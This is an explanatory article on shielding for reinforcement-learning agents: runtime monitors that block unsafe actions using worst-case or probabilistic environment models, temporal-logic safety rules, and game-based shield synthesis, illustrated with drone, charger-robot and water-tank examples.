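# Probabilistic environment models in runtime verification of reinforcement-learning agents

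## Why a monitor for a learning agent needs a model of its environment

Runtime verification is the practice of checking a computer system against a written rule while the system runs. A program called a runtime monitor does this checking at each step. Since 2017, researchers have used such monitors on software agents that learn by trial and error, to block actions before they do harm. To block an action in time, the monitor must predict what could follow from it, which requires a model of the agent's environment. Engineers can build that model as a set of possible outcomes from which an imaginary opponent picks, or they can give each outcome a probability. The choice affects how many actions the monitor blocks and therefore what the agent learns to do.

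### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a drone that delivers parcels in wind. At each step the agent observes the current state, which is the drone's cell on a map grid, and chooses an action, which is a move north, east, south or west. The drone ends up in a new cell and the agent receives a numerical reward. Typically, the reward is positive for reaching the delivery point, negative for a crash and slightly negative for every step in the air.

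The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and learning means improving the policy to increase the return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of all future rewards, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if the agent collects it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. A drone with this objective therefore has an incentive to arrive sooner and may favor a short cut between two buildings.

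The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function P that gives a probability distribution P(s, a) over next states for every state s and action a. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions. For example, in cell 4A of the drone's map, the action north takes the drone to the free cell 4B with probability p. With probability 1 − p, a south-west wind pushes it diagonally into 5B, where there is a building.

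Designers usually do not know P or the rewards. If they did, and the number of states were modest, they could compute the best policy without learning. Instead, the agent has to explore, trying actions partly to find out what they do. Left to itself, it discovers that going north from 4A can end in a wall by hitting the wall. Designers can penalise crashes through the reward, but the agent receives the penalty only after it has crashed. Training does not remove the problem either. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an agent acting on its best current knowledge is still not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

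### From reporting violations to preventing them

A monitor in the strict sense of runtime verification is passive. It analyses the events it receives from the running system and raises a flag when they violate the rule. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes this from runtime adaptation, where the monitor may let a violation happen and then act to limit the damage, and from runtime enforcement, where the monitor alters the system's behaviour to prevent the violation.

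*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) uses cruise control to illustrate the difference between verification and enforcement. A car starts 95 metres behind a vehicle travelling at a steady 50 km/h and must stay more than 10 metres behind it. The car's faulty controller keeps issuing commands to accelerate. Without intervention, the gap eventually falls below 10 metres, and a monitor that only verifies would report the violation at that point. The enforcer cancels a command to accelerate while the gap is still 79 metres, and less than two seconds later inserts a command to slow down.

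Earlier enforcers either halted the program, edited its stream of actions, or held actions back until the whole sequence had proved harmless. These methods don't suit a system that must respond to its environment at every time step. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) gives the example of a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A safety device for this controller cannot stop the lights or delay its output to see what traffic does next. It has to correct a wrong output at once, without knowing the future inputs, and it should leave every harmless output alone. A drone in flight is under the same constraints because it, too, must act at every step.

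Bloem and colleagues gave the name "shield" to a device of this kind. For a learning agent, a shield is a runtime monitor that also intervenes, by withholding or replacing actions it judges unsafe. It comes in two forms:

- A *pre-shield* acts before the agent decides. Given the state s, it returns the set of allowed actions, and the agent chooses from that set.
- A *post-shield* acts after the agent has decided. Given the state s and the chosen action a, it passes a on if a is allowed and otherwise substitutes another action, such as braking or the agent's own second choice.

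Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, distinguish "preemptive" shielding, which limits the actions an agent can choose from, from "post-posed" shielding, which replaces unsafe actions after the agent has chosen them. Both can use the same judgement about safety, and Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show how to convert one into the other. A post-shield becomes a pre-shield if the agent is allowed only the actions that the post-shield would leave unchanged. The reverse conversion also needs a rule for picking the replacement action. In practice, the choice between them tends to depend on the learning software. A pre-shield needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, whereas a post-shield can be added to a finished agent without modifying it, although replacing actions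 during training also changes the feedback from which the agent learns.

Heck and colleagues stress that a shield does not depend on the agent's policy. This is convenient when the policy is a large neural network that changes after every batch of experience, because nobody has to analyse the network to trust the shield. But the shield's predictions also cannot rely on the agent behaving sensibly later, so they must be based on knowledge of the environment and the shield's own power to intervene again.

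### Why the present state is not enough

Suppose a car must never go over a cliff. If a monitor only kept checking whether the car was on solid ground, the check would pass until the car reached the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues use this case to explain why a shield has to plan ahead, because the car must slow down long before the monitor could detect anything abnormal, such as falling.

Ordinary stopping distances show how much warning the shield needs. According to Highway Code figures reproduced by Driving Theory 4 All, a car at 70 mph travels 75 metres under braking, on top of the distance it covers while the driver reacts. A car travelling at that speed 60 metres from the edge has broken no rule, but it can no longer stop in time. A monitor that looked one second ahead would not help much, because it would first detect a fault about 31 metres from the edge, less than half the braking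 distance.

The shield must exclude every state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation, and it must intervene one action earlier, while a better action is still available. Whether an action is safe therefore depends on what can follow it. To work that out, a program needs a description of how each action changes the state and what else may happen meanwhile, such as a gust of wind or another vehicle pulling out. This description is a model of the environment.

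People turn to reinforcement learning largely because they lack a model of the environment, but a shield needs a much simpler model than the agent would. It can leave out everything irrelevant to the rule, which for the drone includes the temperature and even the address on the parcel. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) report in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that the safety-relevant models in their experiments, on the arcade game Pac-Man and on warehouse robots, were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than full models would have been. Alshiekh and colleagues add that the model can be coarse, and that the designers can know the environment only approximately, as long as the model errs on the side of caution.

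The model cannot, however, leave out a danger. A shield built on a model of dry roads will brake too late on ice. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield's guarantee is always relative to its model, and that the shield offers no protection against safety-relevant facts missing from that model.

### One move, two models

When the drone in cell 4A takes the action north, it can end up in the free cell 4B or in the building at 5B. Both kinds of model list these two outcomes but attach different information to them.

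A worst-case model removes the probabilities and treats the move as part of a game. The agent chooses north, and an opponent representing the environment then chooses whether the drone lands in 4B or 5B. The opponent is a mathematical device for ensuring that a plan works for every listed outcome, since a plan that works against the worst choices also works against the others. Because the opponent can choose 5B, north is unsafe.

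The probabilistic model is the MDP itself or a reduced version of it. In one experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5 per cent. With that figure, moving north carries a 5 per cent risk, counting only this move, and the monitor's verdict depends on how much risk the designers accept.

| Drone in 4A, action north | Worst-case model | Probabilistic model |
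|---|---|---|
| Lands in 4B (free) | the opponent may choose this | probability 0.95 |
| Lands in 5B (building) | the opponent may choose this | probability 0.05 |
| Verdict on the action | blocked | allowed if the designers accept a risk of 0.05, blocked if they accept only 0.03 |

The worst-case model requires less information, because its builders need to know what can happen but not how often. Könighofer and colleagues give a shortage of data as one reason for choosing it. Its guarantee is also stronger, because it holds however the wind behaves within the listed outcomes. The drawback is that a one-in-a-million gust counts as much as a daily one. Similarly, sensors and motors fail occasionally, but if the opponent may make them fail at every step, there may be no safe way to fly. Jansen and colleagues observe more generally that a learning agent may have no policy that meets a demand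 for zero risk.

Probabilities let the designers tolerate rare failures, but somebody must supply and defend the numbers and decide how much risk is acceptable. If no risk is acceptable, the exact probabilities don't matter, because any possible failure with a positive probability rules out an action. The two models then block the same actions over the same span of time.

A single model can also combine the two treatments. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) supports models in which some events follow probabilities and other players act as opponents. Such a model would suit a drone that faces both well-measured wind and a second aircraft whose intentions are unknown.

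### What "deterministic" means here

Much of the literature calls the worst-case model "deterministic", meaning that it contains no probabilities and that the next state is fixed once the agent and the opponent have both made their choices. The term misleads newcomers because a deterministic model ordinarily gives each action exactly one outcome, whereas north from 4A still has two in the drone's worst-case model. The formal definition in Alshiekh and colleagues works the same way. Their environment model is a deterministic automaton, a machine with finitely many states, which reads the agent's action together with a label for what the agent's surroundings did. The action and label together determine the machine's next state, but the environment picks the label.

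*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) adds to the confusion by calling a shield "deterministic" if it classes every action as either safe or unsafe. By that standard, even the shield of Jansen and colleagues is deterministic, despite the probabilities in its model, because it compares each action's risk with a limit and then either blocks or allows the action. Since "deterministic" can describe either the shield's verdict or the environment model, "worst-case model" is a safer name for a model without probabilities.

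### Where shields came from

Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for reactive systems, such as hardware controllers, which respond continuously to inputs. Some designs are too complex to verify in full, or come from suppliers who keep the internals secret, so they proposed enforcing a few critical rules and leaving the rest of the design alone. In 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues applied a shield to a learning agent, using a worst-case model of the environment. Jansen and colleagues added probabilities in 2018, with a shield that blocks an action when its risk is too high compared with that of the safest action available. Shielding is related to older ideas, notably supervisory control theory from the 1980s, in which a high-level controller disables some of the actions of a lower-level one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shielding as a canonical idea in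 safe reinforcement learning. In the same year, however, Pranger and Könighofer found few applications in reinforcement-learning research, and blamed a lack of convenient software and the effort and expertise needed to write the model.

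## Writing the safety rule and turning it into a monitor

The drone's rule was to stay out of cells that contain a building, which a program can check by looking at one state. But many useful rules concern the order or timing of events. For example, a warehouse robot may have to reach its charger soon after a low-battery warning, and no single state shows whether it did. Engineers can write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs. Software then translates the formula into a small state machine that follows the robot's behaviour step by step.

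### The language of the rule

An LTL formula describes a trace, which is a sequence of states. Each state carries labels, such as "collision" or "charger", that are either true or false there. A formula combines labels using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), together with four temporal operators:

| Operator | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X (next) | X charger | the robot is at the charger one step from now |
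| G (always) | G ¬collision | the robot never collides |
| F (eventually) | F goal | the robot is at the goal now or at some later step |
| U (until) | ¬enter U light | the robot stays out of the room until the light is on, and the light does come on |

The formula in the "until" entry is false if the light never comes on, even if the robot waits outside for ever. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that about half of a class of 57 students overlooked the requirement that the second condition eventually become true when they translated formulas into English. A variant called weak until, written W, drops this requirement.

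A formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first state of the trace, so a rule for a whole run normally begins with G. Operators can also be nested. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank whose inflow valve wears out if it switches too often, so each new setting must last at least three seconds. With one step per second, the half of this rule that covers closing the valve is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)). Whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

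### What a monitor can refute

A monitor has access only to the part of the trace that has already happened. A finite stretch of behaviour is a bad prefix if every possible continuation violates the rule. For G ¬collision, any finite trace that contains a collision is a bad prefix, since nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the crash. A safety property is one for which every violating trace begins with a bad prefix. According to Alechina and Logan's *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a formula is in this class if it uses only the temporal operators X and G and applies "not" only to individual labels. Weak until can also be used, because a robot that enters a dark room has broken "do not enter before the light is on" at that moment.

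"Eventually reach the goal" is a liveness property and has no bad prefix, since a robot that has circled the warehouse for a thousand steps may still reach the goal on the next one. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, note that a violation of a general LTL property shows up as a bad cycle. An analyst with a complete model of the robot can search for such a cycle, but a monitor watching the robot cannot tell whether it will circle forever or eventually reach the goal.

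For this reason, monitors for LTL commonly use the three verdicts "true", "false" and "unknown". *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) explains that the monitor returns "true" or "false" only if no continuation could change the answer. A monitor for F goal returns "unknown" until the robot arrives and "true" from then on. For G(request → F answer), which requires an answer to every request, the verdict stays "unknown" forever, because a future request might go unanswered and a pending one might still be answered. A programmer also can't always work out the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Before the robot has done anything, "the light is on at some point" and "the light is off at some point" are both unknown, but their disjunction is already certain to be true.

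The simplest way to handle goals like these is to add a deadline. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because the first 30 minutes of the trace are enough to show a violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes another option, which is to block any action that would make the goal impossible, such as a detour that would drain the drone's battery. The goal then stays within reach, but the drone gets there only if the agent cooperates, for instance by continuing to try every allowed action from time to time. A shield can also force the agent towards the goal, but choosing when to do so is hard, because the agent might have gone there by itself a little later. One proposed solution assigns penalties to violations and interventions and weighs them against each other.

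### The charger rule as an automaton

Take the rule "after a low-battery warning, the robot is at the charger within three steps". In LTL, it becomes

G(low → (charger ∨ X charger ∨ XX charger ∨ XXX charger)).

The English sentence does not specify what happens if the warning comes on while the robot is already at the charger. Under this formula, the requirement is already met in that case. Deleting the first "charger" inside the brackets would instead require the robot to be there at one of the next three steps.

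A safety automaton for this rule needs five states. It starts with no deadline pending, reads the labels of each new state of the world and moves as follows:

| Automaton state | Robot at charger | Robot elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline pending | no deadline pending | three steps left if there is a warning, otherwise no change |
| Three steps left | no deadline pending | two steps left |
| Two steps left | no deadline pending | one step left |
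| One step left | no deadline pending | violated |
| Violated | violated | violated |

A second warning does not restart the countdown, since the first warning's deadline still applies. If it did restart the countdown, a warning light that stayed on would keep resetting the count to three, and the robot could put off charging forever. One countdown is enough because the earliest deadline is the strictest, and one visit to the charger satisfies every pending warning.

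Here is the automaton on two traces that are identical up to step 3:

| Step | Good trace | Automaton | Bad trace | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no warning | no deadline pending | no warning | no deadline pending |
| 1 | warning | three steps left | warning | three steps left |
| 2 | warning | two steps left | warning | two steps left |
| 3 | warning | one step left | warning | one step left |
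| 4 | at charger | no deadline pending | warning | violated |
| 5 | no warning | no deadline pending | at charger | violated |

Steps 0 to 4 of the second trace form a bad prefix. Arriving at step 5 does not help, because the automaton never leaves the violated state. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls such a state a trap state and explains that any continuation of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix.

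A deadline of k steps requires k + 2 states by this method, so the charger automaton stays small even with a long deadline. For some other formulas, the automaton is much larger. According to Alechina and Logan, its size in the worst case is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, growing like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) attributes this growth to two stages of the construction. Translating the formula into an automaton for infinite traces can increase the size exponentially, and deriving the monitor from that automaton can do so again.

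### Combining the rule with the environment

The automaton detects a missed deadline only after the deadline has passed. If the robot is ten cells away with one step left, a violation is already certain, but the automaton cannot detect this because it contains no map. A shield therefore combines the automaton with the environment model in a structure called a product.

Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the environment model and q is a state of the automaton. When the agent takes an action, the environment model moves from s to a new state s′. The automaton reads the labels of s′ and moves from q to the corresponding q′. If the model is an MDP, the product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability as the MDP moves from s to s′. In a worst-case model, the opponent picks s′, and the automaton moves to q′ in the same way.

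The designers then mark every pair whose second half is "violated". The original rule holds exactly as long as the product never enters a marked state. This works for the valve rule and any other safety property, so the algorithms that compute which actions to allow need to handle only one kind of rule, "never enter a marked state". The next section describes one such algorithm, which treats the product as a game.

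The product also gives the shield memory. Suppose the robot is two cells from the charger, can move one cell per step and meets no obstacles. With three steps left, it can wait one step. With two left, it must set off now, and with one left, it is too late. The robot's position is the same in all three cases, and only the automaton state distinguishes them.

This memory makes the model larger. A warehouse with 100 cells and an on/off warning light has 200 environment states, and combining them with five automaton states gives up to 1,000 pairs. Merging all violated pairs into a single state reduces the maximum to 801. The product for the water tank had 602 states after Alshiekh and colleagues merged pairs in a similar way.

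If the real environment does something that the model rules out, their product treats everything from then on as safe, which affects the guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues reason that a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model, but Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable. A designer who disagrees with it could have the shield switch to a fallback, such as stopping the robot, as soon as it observes behaviour outside the model.

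### Adding a probability

LTL has no way to express "rarely". For that, researchers often use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds an operator P for probability and lets temporal operators carry a limit on the number of steps. Consider the formula

P≤0.01 [F≤20 collision].

It means that the probability of a collision within the next 20 steps is at most 1 per cent. Here 0.01 is the threshold, the highest accepted probability of a violation, and 20 is the horizon, the number of steps over which that probability is calculated. The grammar in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has no separate symbol for "eventually within 20 steps", but this can be written with a step-limited version of "until".

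The formula contains a probability, but it is still either true or false. *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018) describes the P operator as the counterpart of "on every path" and "on some path" in logics without probability. In an MDP, the probability also depends on what the agent does, so the reader needs to know which policy the formula refers to. Shields often use the safest available policy, in which case they compare the minimal risk with the threshold.

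On the product, the same notation works for any safety property. For the charger rule, the designers can limit P[F≤20 violated]. Suppose that each move towards the charger fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot where it was. If the robot is two cells away with two steps left, both moves must succeed, so the risk of missing the deadline is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. With three steps left, one move can fail, and the risk falls to 0.028. A threshold of 0.05 would allow the second situation but not the first. In a worst-case model, both would count as unsafe because the opponent could make every move fail.

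How strict a threshold is depends on its horizon. A drone with a constant 0.05 per cent chance of colliding at each step satisfies the formula above, since its risk over 20 steps is just under 1 per cent. Over 2,000 steps, its risk is 63 per cent. Without a horizon, the probability of a collision approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests matching the horizon to something physical, such as the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the duration of a safety procedure.

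### A bound on the run or a bound at each state

Even with both numbers fixed, the sentence "the risk of a collision is at most 10 per cent" can impose two different requirements. It can mean that the probability of a collision during the whole run, calculated from the starting state, must not exceed 0.1. It can also set a limit that the shield checks at each state, allowing an action if the agent could still keep the risk over the next few steps within 0.1 after taking it.

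*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference with a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a cautious action A and a risky action B. The risk over four steps must be at most 0.1, and any policy that takes B at most once meets this requirement. The question is whether the shield should allow B at the second step.

The monitor could allow B, because the agent can choose A from then on and stay within the limit. It could allow B only if the agent has not already taken it. Or it could forbid B altogether, which is simple but in other tasks might leave the agent with no permitted action. The article prefers the first option but acknowledges that the same reasoning permits B again at every later step. If each use of B causes an accident with probability 0.1, an agent that takes it four times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. The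 second option keeps the risk of the whole run within bounds, but it forbids B after one use even if that use caused no accident.

A safety claim therefore depends on the state from which risk is measured. Heck and colleagues define probabilistic safety as a bound on risk from the starting state, and show that shields that assess each state separately can let the risk exceed that bound. A later section examines this problem.

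### Rule templates and the WiseML framework

It is easy to make mistakes when writing the formula. Greenman and colleagues began their study after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in the room noticed. In their surveys, two groups of students got 47 per cent of translations from English into LTL wrong. Researchers who had used LTL before, most of them in formal methods, got 28 per cent wrong. The most common mistake was to leave out an "always", which is written G in LTL. Without the G at the front, the charger rule would apply only to a warning at the first step, and the monitor would ignore every later one.

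One remedy is to offer engineers a few ready-made templates. In 2019, Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took this approach in a framework called WiseML, which surrounds a learning agent with monitors. They tested it in a grid world with pools of water, a door and a light switch. The designer describes each rule with one of four patterns and adds a context C in which the rule applies:

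| Pattern | Formula | Example from the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | C → G ¬A | near water, never step into it |
| Universality | C → G A | near a light switch, the light is on |
| Precedence | C → G(¬B W A) | at a door, do not enter before the light is on |
| Response | C → G(A → F B) | at a door, if it is closed, eventually open it |

At each step, a perception component turns the agent's raw observations into labels such as "facing water". A "meta-monitor" activates the monitors whose context applies, which check the agent's proposed action. A monitor in shaping mode only changes the reward. In enforcing mode it also blocks the action, and the designer can specify a replacement or let the agent propose another.

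The formulas don't quite match the software. In standard LTL, C → G ¬A checks the context only at the start of the run and, if it holds then, forbids A throughout the run. The meta-monitor applies the rule whenever the context arises, which corresponds to G(C → ¬A). Templates reduce the opportunities for error, but the templates themselves still have to be correct.

The response pattern contains an "eventually" and so has no bad prefix. Mallozzi and colleagues instead enforce the response at the next step, so an agent facing a closed door must open it at once. This is stricter than the formula, but it works in their grid because the agent can always operate the door or switch immediately. Their water rule needs no planning because a step forward always takes the agent into the cell in front of it. On a slippery floor, the monitor would need a model of where the agent might slide.

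The team ran the agent 10 times with WiseML and 10 times without it in each of 150 randomly generated grids. The agent with monitors never stepped into water. In runs that converged on a solution, the agent without monitors stepped into water thousands of times per run on average. The monitored agent also learned faster, but this can't be attributed to blocking alone, because WiseML also changed the rewards and operated the switch and the door for the agent.

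### Mistakes in the specification

Mallozzi and colleagues state that their result assumes the rules are correct and perception works. A monitor cannot check either assumption on its own.

The designers may have left out a hazard. The charger rule doesn't mention people, so a robot that runs someone over on its way to the charger still satisfies it. The rule also allows the robot to touch the charger and leave with an empty battery.

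A label may be wrong even when the formula is right. If the docking sensor reports "at charger" when the plug has not engaged, the automaton returns to "no deadline pending" and the battery runs down without the monitor recording a violation. Similarly, a shield can keep the agent out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera system has recognised the obstacle.

Sometimes no policy can meet the rule. A robot that is five cells from the charger when the warning comes on cannot get there in three steps. The formula itself may also be wrong. Some of Greenman's participants used G(red) U ¬red to describe a red light that stays on until it goes off. If the light starts on, nothing can satisfy this formula, because it requires the light to stay on forever and also to go off later. Logicians call a rule realizable if some system can satisfy it however the environment behaves.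 Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) pursue this property for robots whose positions and movements vary continuously in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

An impossible rule is the easiest of these mistakes to catch before deployment, because the computation on the product finds no safe action from the starting state. The designers can then lengthen the deadline, trigger the warning earlier or accept some risk.

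## Modelling the environment as an opponent

The drone example covered one move, but to build a working shield, designers need a model of every move and a way to compute what an opponent could force over many moves. Alshiekh and colleagues gave the standard construction for learning agents. They choose which facts about the environment the shield will see, write an automaton for how those facts can change, combine it with the automaton for the rule, and solve the result as a game.

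Their hot-water tank example, the source of the valve rule in the previous section, is small enough to solve by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Whether the valve is open or closed, 0 to 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The agent decides when to open and close the valve to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance.

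### From the real tank to an automaton

The first component is an observer function f, which maps each real state to a label. A real state of the tank might include the exact level, the temperature and the heater's power. For the shield, f keeps only the level, in bands one litre wide, so 57.3 and 57.8 litres get the same label.

The second component is the abstraction, an automaton that reads an action and a label at each step and checks whether the level could have changed in that way. With the valve open, the level rises by between 0 litres a second (1 in, 1 out) and 2 litres a second (2 in, 0 out). A tank in the band that starts at 57 litres can therefore stay there or move to the band starting at 58 or 59. With the valve closed, the tank stays in its band or drops to the one below. Any other change sends the automaton to an error state.

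An automaton is an abstraction of the real environment only if no real trace ever drives it into that error state. The automaton must accept everything the tank can do, but it may also accept things the tank never does, such as a week in which nobody draws any water. This makes it an over-approximation. If the valve could deliver 2.5 litres a second, the automaton would not be an abstraction of this tank, and the guarantees below would not apply.

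A finite automaton can cover even an MDP with infinitely many states, as it does here, where the exact level can take any value between 0 and 100.

### The game

The rule's automaton has six states apart from its error state. The valve is either open or closed, and in each case it can switch immediately, must wait one more second, or must wait two. Pairing these six states with 100 level bands gives 600 game states. Alshiekh and colleagues add one state for all violations of the rule and one "paradise" state for all behaviour that the abstraction excludes, which makes the 602 states mentioned earlier.

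In each round, the environment reveals a label and the agent answers with an action, and the rounds continue forever. The agent wins if the play never reaches a violation. A strategy for the agent is winning if it achieves this against every sequence of labels the environment could choose, and the winning region W is the set of states from which the agent has such a strategy.

### Working backwards from the violations

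The usual algorithm finds W by computing its complement, the losing states. It starts with the set B₀ of states that already violate the rule and enlarges this set round by round:

Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ together with every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome in Bₖ.

The opponent can stop the agent from escaping only if every action has at least one bad outcome. The algorithm stops when a round adds no states to the set, and every state outside the set then belongs to W.

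For the tank, the labels in the rule's automaton treat a level below 1 litre as dry and a level above 99 as an overflow. The calculation then takes two rounds, and a third confirms that nothing is left to add:

| Round | Losing states added at low levels | Losing states added at high levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | valve must stay closed for one or two more seconds, level between 1 and 2 | valve must stay open for one or two more seconds, level between 97 and 99 |
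| 2 | valve must stay closed for two more seconds, level between 2 and 3 | valve must stay open for two more seconds, level between 95 and 97 |
| 3 | none | none |

In the first row, one more second can empty or overfill the tank, and the agent cannot switch the valve without breaking the three-second rule. In the second row, one more second can lead to a state in the first row. All states where the agent is free to switch the valve remain, because at least one of the two settings is always safe there.

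The drone's map works the same way. In the part shown in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cell 4A is a losing state because the wind can push the drone into building 5B whether it heads north or east. The algorithm then looks for cells from which the wind can force the drone into 4A or another losing cell.

The rounds must end because the number of states is finite. Bloem and colleagues note that the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of states and transitions, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second. If a state joins the losing set in round k, the opponent can force a violation from it within k moves. In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) therefore use the order in which states join the set to measure how close a system is to a violation.

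The designers also use the classical result that, from each state of such a game, exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy. If the environment has one from the starting state, this proves that no shield can enforce the rule in this model. Failing to find a safe policy by trial and error would not prove that.

### The finished shield

In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that lead to a state in W whatever label comes next. For the tank, this produces a short table of instructions whenever the valve is free to switch:

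| Valve now | Level in litres | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | below 2 | open only |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | open or stay closed |
| Closed | above 93 | stay closed only |
| Open | below 4 | stay open only |
| Open | 4 to 97 | close or stay open |
| Open | above 97 | close only |

Alshiekh and colleagues report the limits of 93 and 4, and the other two follow from the same arithmetic. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which at 2 litres a second, with no outflow, raises the level by 6 litres. The level must not end above 99, so the highest level at which opening is safe is 99 − 6 = 93. The 100-litre capacity alone would permit opening at any level below 94, so one litre of the margin comes from the choice of labels.

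Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres can drain away. At least 1 litre must remain, so the agent may close the valve only at 4 litres or more. When the level drops below 2 litres, the shield makes the agent open the valve, and because of this limit it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. In the worst case the level never reaches 4, because an inflow of 1 litre a second can exactly match the outflow. The valve then stays open indefinitely, but the tank does not run dry.

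A post-shield replaces a blocked action with one that keeps the game in W, which for the tank is always the other valve setting.

### Correctness and minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two theorems about shields built in this way. The first, correctness, is that if the abstraction is valid, no trace that the agent, the shield and the environment can produce together violates the rule, and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The play starts in W, where every state has at least one action whose outcomes all lie in W. The shield allows only these actions, so the play stays in W, and no state in W violates the rule. The proof does not depend on the agent's policy, so it also covers an untrained agent that acts at random.

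A shield that allowed only one safe action in every state would be correct, but it could restrict the agent more than necessary. The second theorem, minimum interference, rules out such unnecessary restrictions. It states that whenever the shield blocks an action, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which a violation would have positive probability after that action, whatever the agent did later.

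The proof uses an artificial MDP that gives equal probability to every outcome the abstraction permits. For example, an agent may try to close the valve at 3.5 litres. Each second, the level in the artificial tank either stays in its band or drops to the next one down, each with probability 1/2. With probability 1/8, it drops three times in a row, to below 1 litre, before the agent can reopen the valve. A shield that has to be correct for every tank matching the description must therefore forbid the action.

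If the real household never draws more than half a litre a second, closing the valve at 3.5 litres leaves at least 2 litres after three seconds and is harmless. The shield still blocks it because the designers' abstraction also covers tanks in which closing the valve would be dangerous. This does not violate the theorem, since "minimum" means minimum among shields that are correct for all the environments in the abstraction, and some of the actions they block may be harmless in the real one.

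With better information about the tank, designers could establish the half-litre limit and write a tighter abstraction. The resulting shield could let the agent close the valve from 2.5 litres upwards. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove more generally that taking options away from the opponent never shrinks the winning region. In each round of the backward computation, an opponent with fewer outcomes to choose from can force a violation from the same states or only some of them. Taking actions away from the agent can shrink the winning region.

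Heck and colleagues restate the two theorems for a known MDP in terms of policies. A shield has strong safety if every policy is safe once the shield has corrected it, and strong permissiveness if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. When the designers accept no risk, the classical shield has both properties, but it may still block most actions.

### When the real environment leaves the abstraction

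If a pressure surge adds 3 litres to the tank in one second, a change the abstraction excludes, the game moves to the paradise state, which counts as a win for the agent. A shield that follows the construction exactly will from then on allow every action, including opening the valve at 98 litres. A single false reading from the level sensor would have the same effect. The correctness theorem gives no guarantee in these cases because its condition no longer holds.

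The construction requires this convention, even though it looks risky. If impossible outcomes counted as losses for the agent, the opponent could choose one at the first opportunity and win from every state, so no shield would exist. Hsain and Almuhammadi face the same problem with an attacker who has a limited budget. If they marked the states in which the attacker has exceeded the budget as unsafe, the attacker could always win by exceeding it, so they delete the forbidden moves instead. Bloem and colleagues, whose first shields guarded hardware designs, use the convention to make their shields smaller. The software has more freedom in building a shield that may "behave arbitrarily" once a design breaks a property they had assumed it satisfies.

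In an experiment from *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025), an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run after high water and must be off after a methane reading, since pumping could ignite the gas. The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. Without that assumption, the two rules can conflict, and no shield could enforce both. One shield tested enforced both rules but let the agent's own action through whenever they conflicted. The agent succeeded in all its training runs, where the assumption held, and in none of the tests where the assumption was violated.

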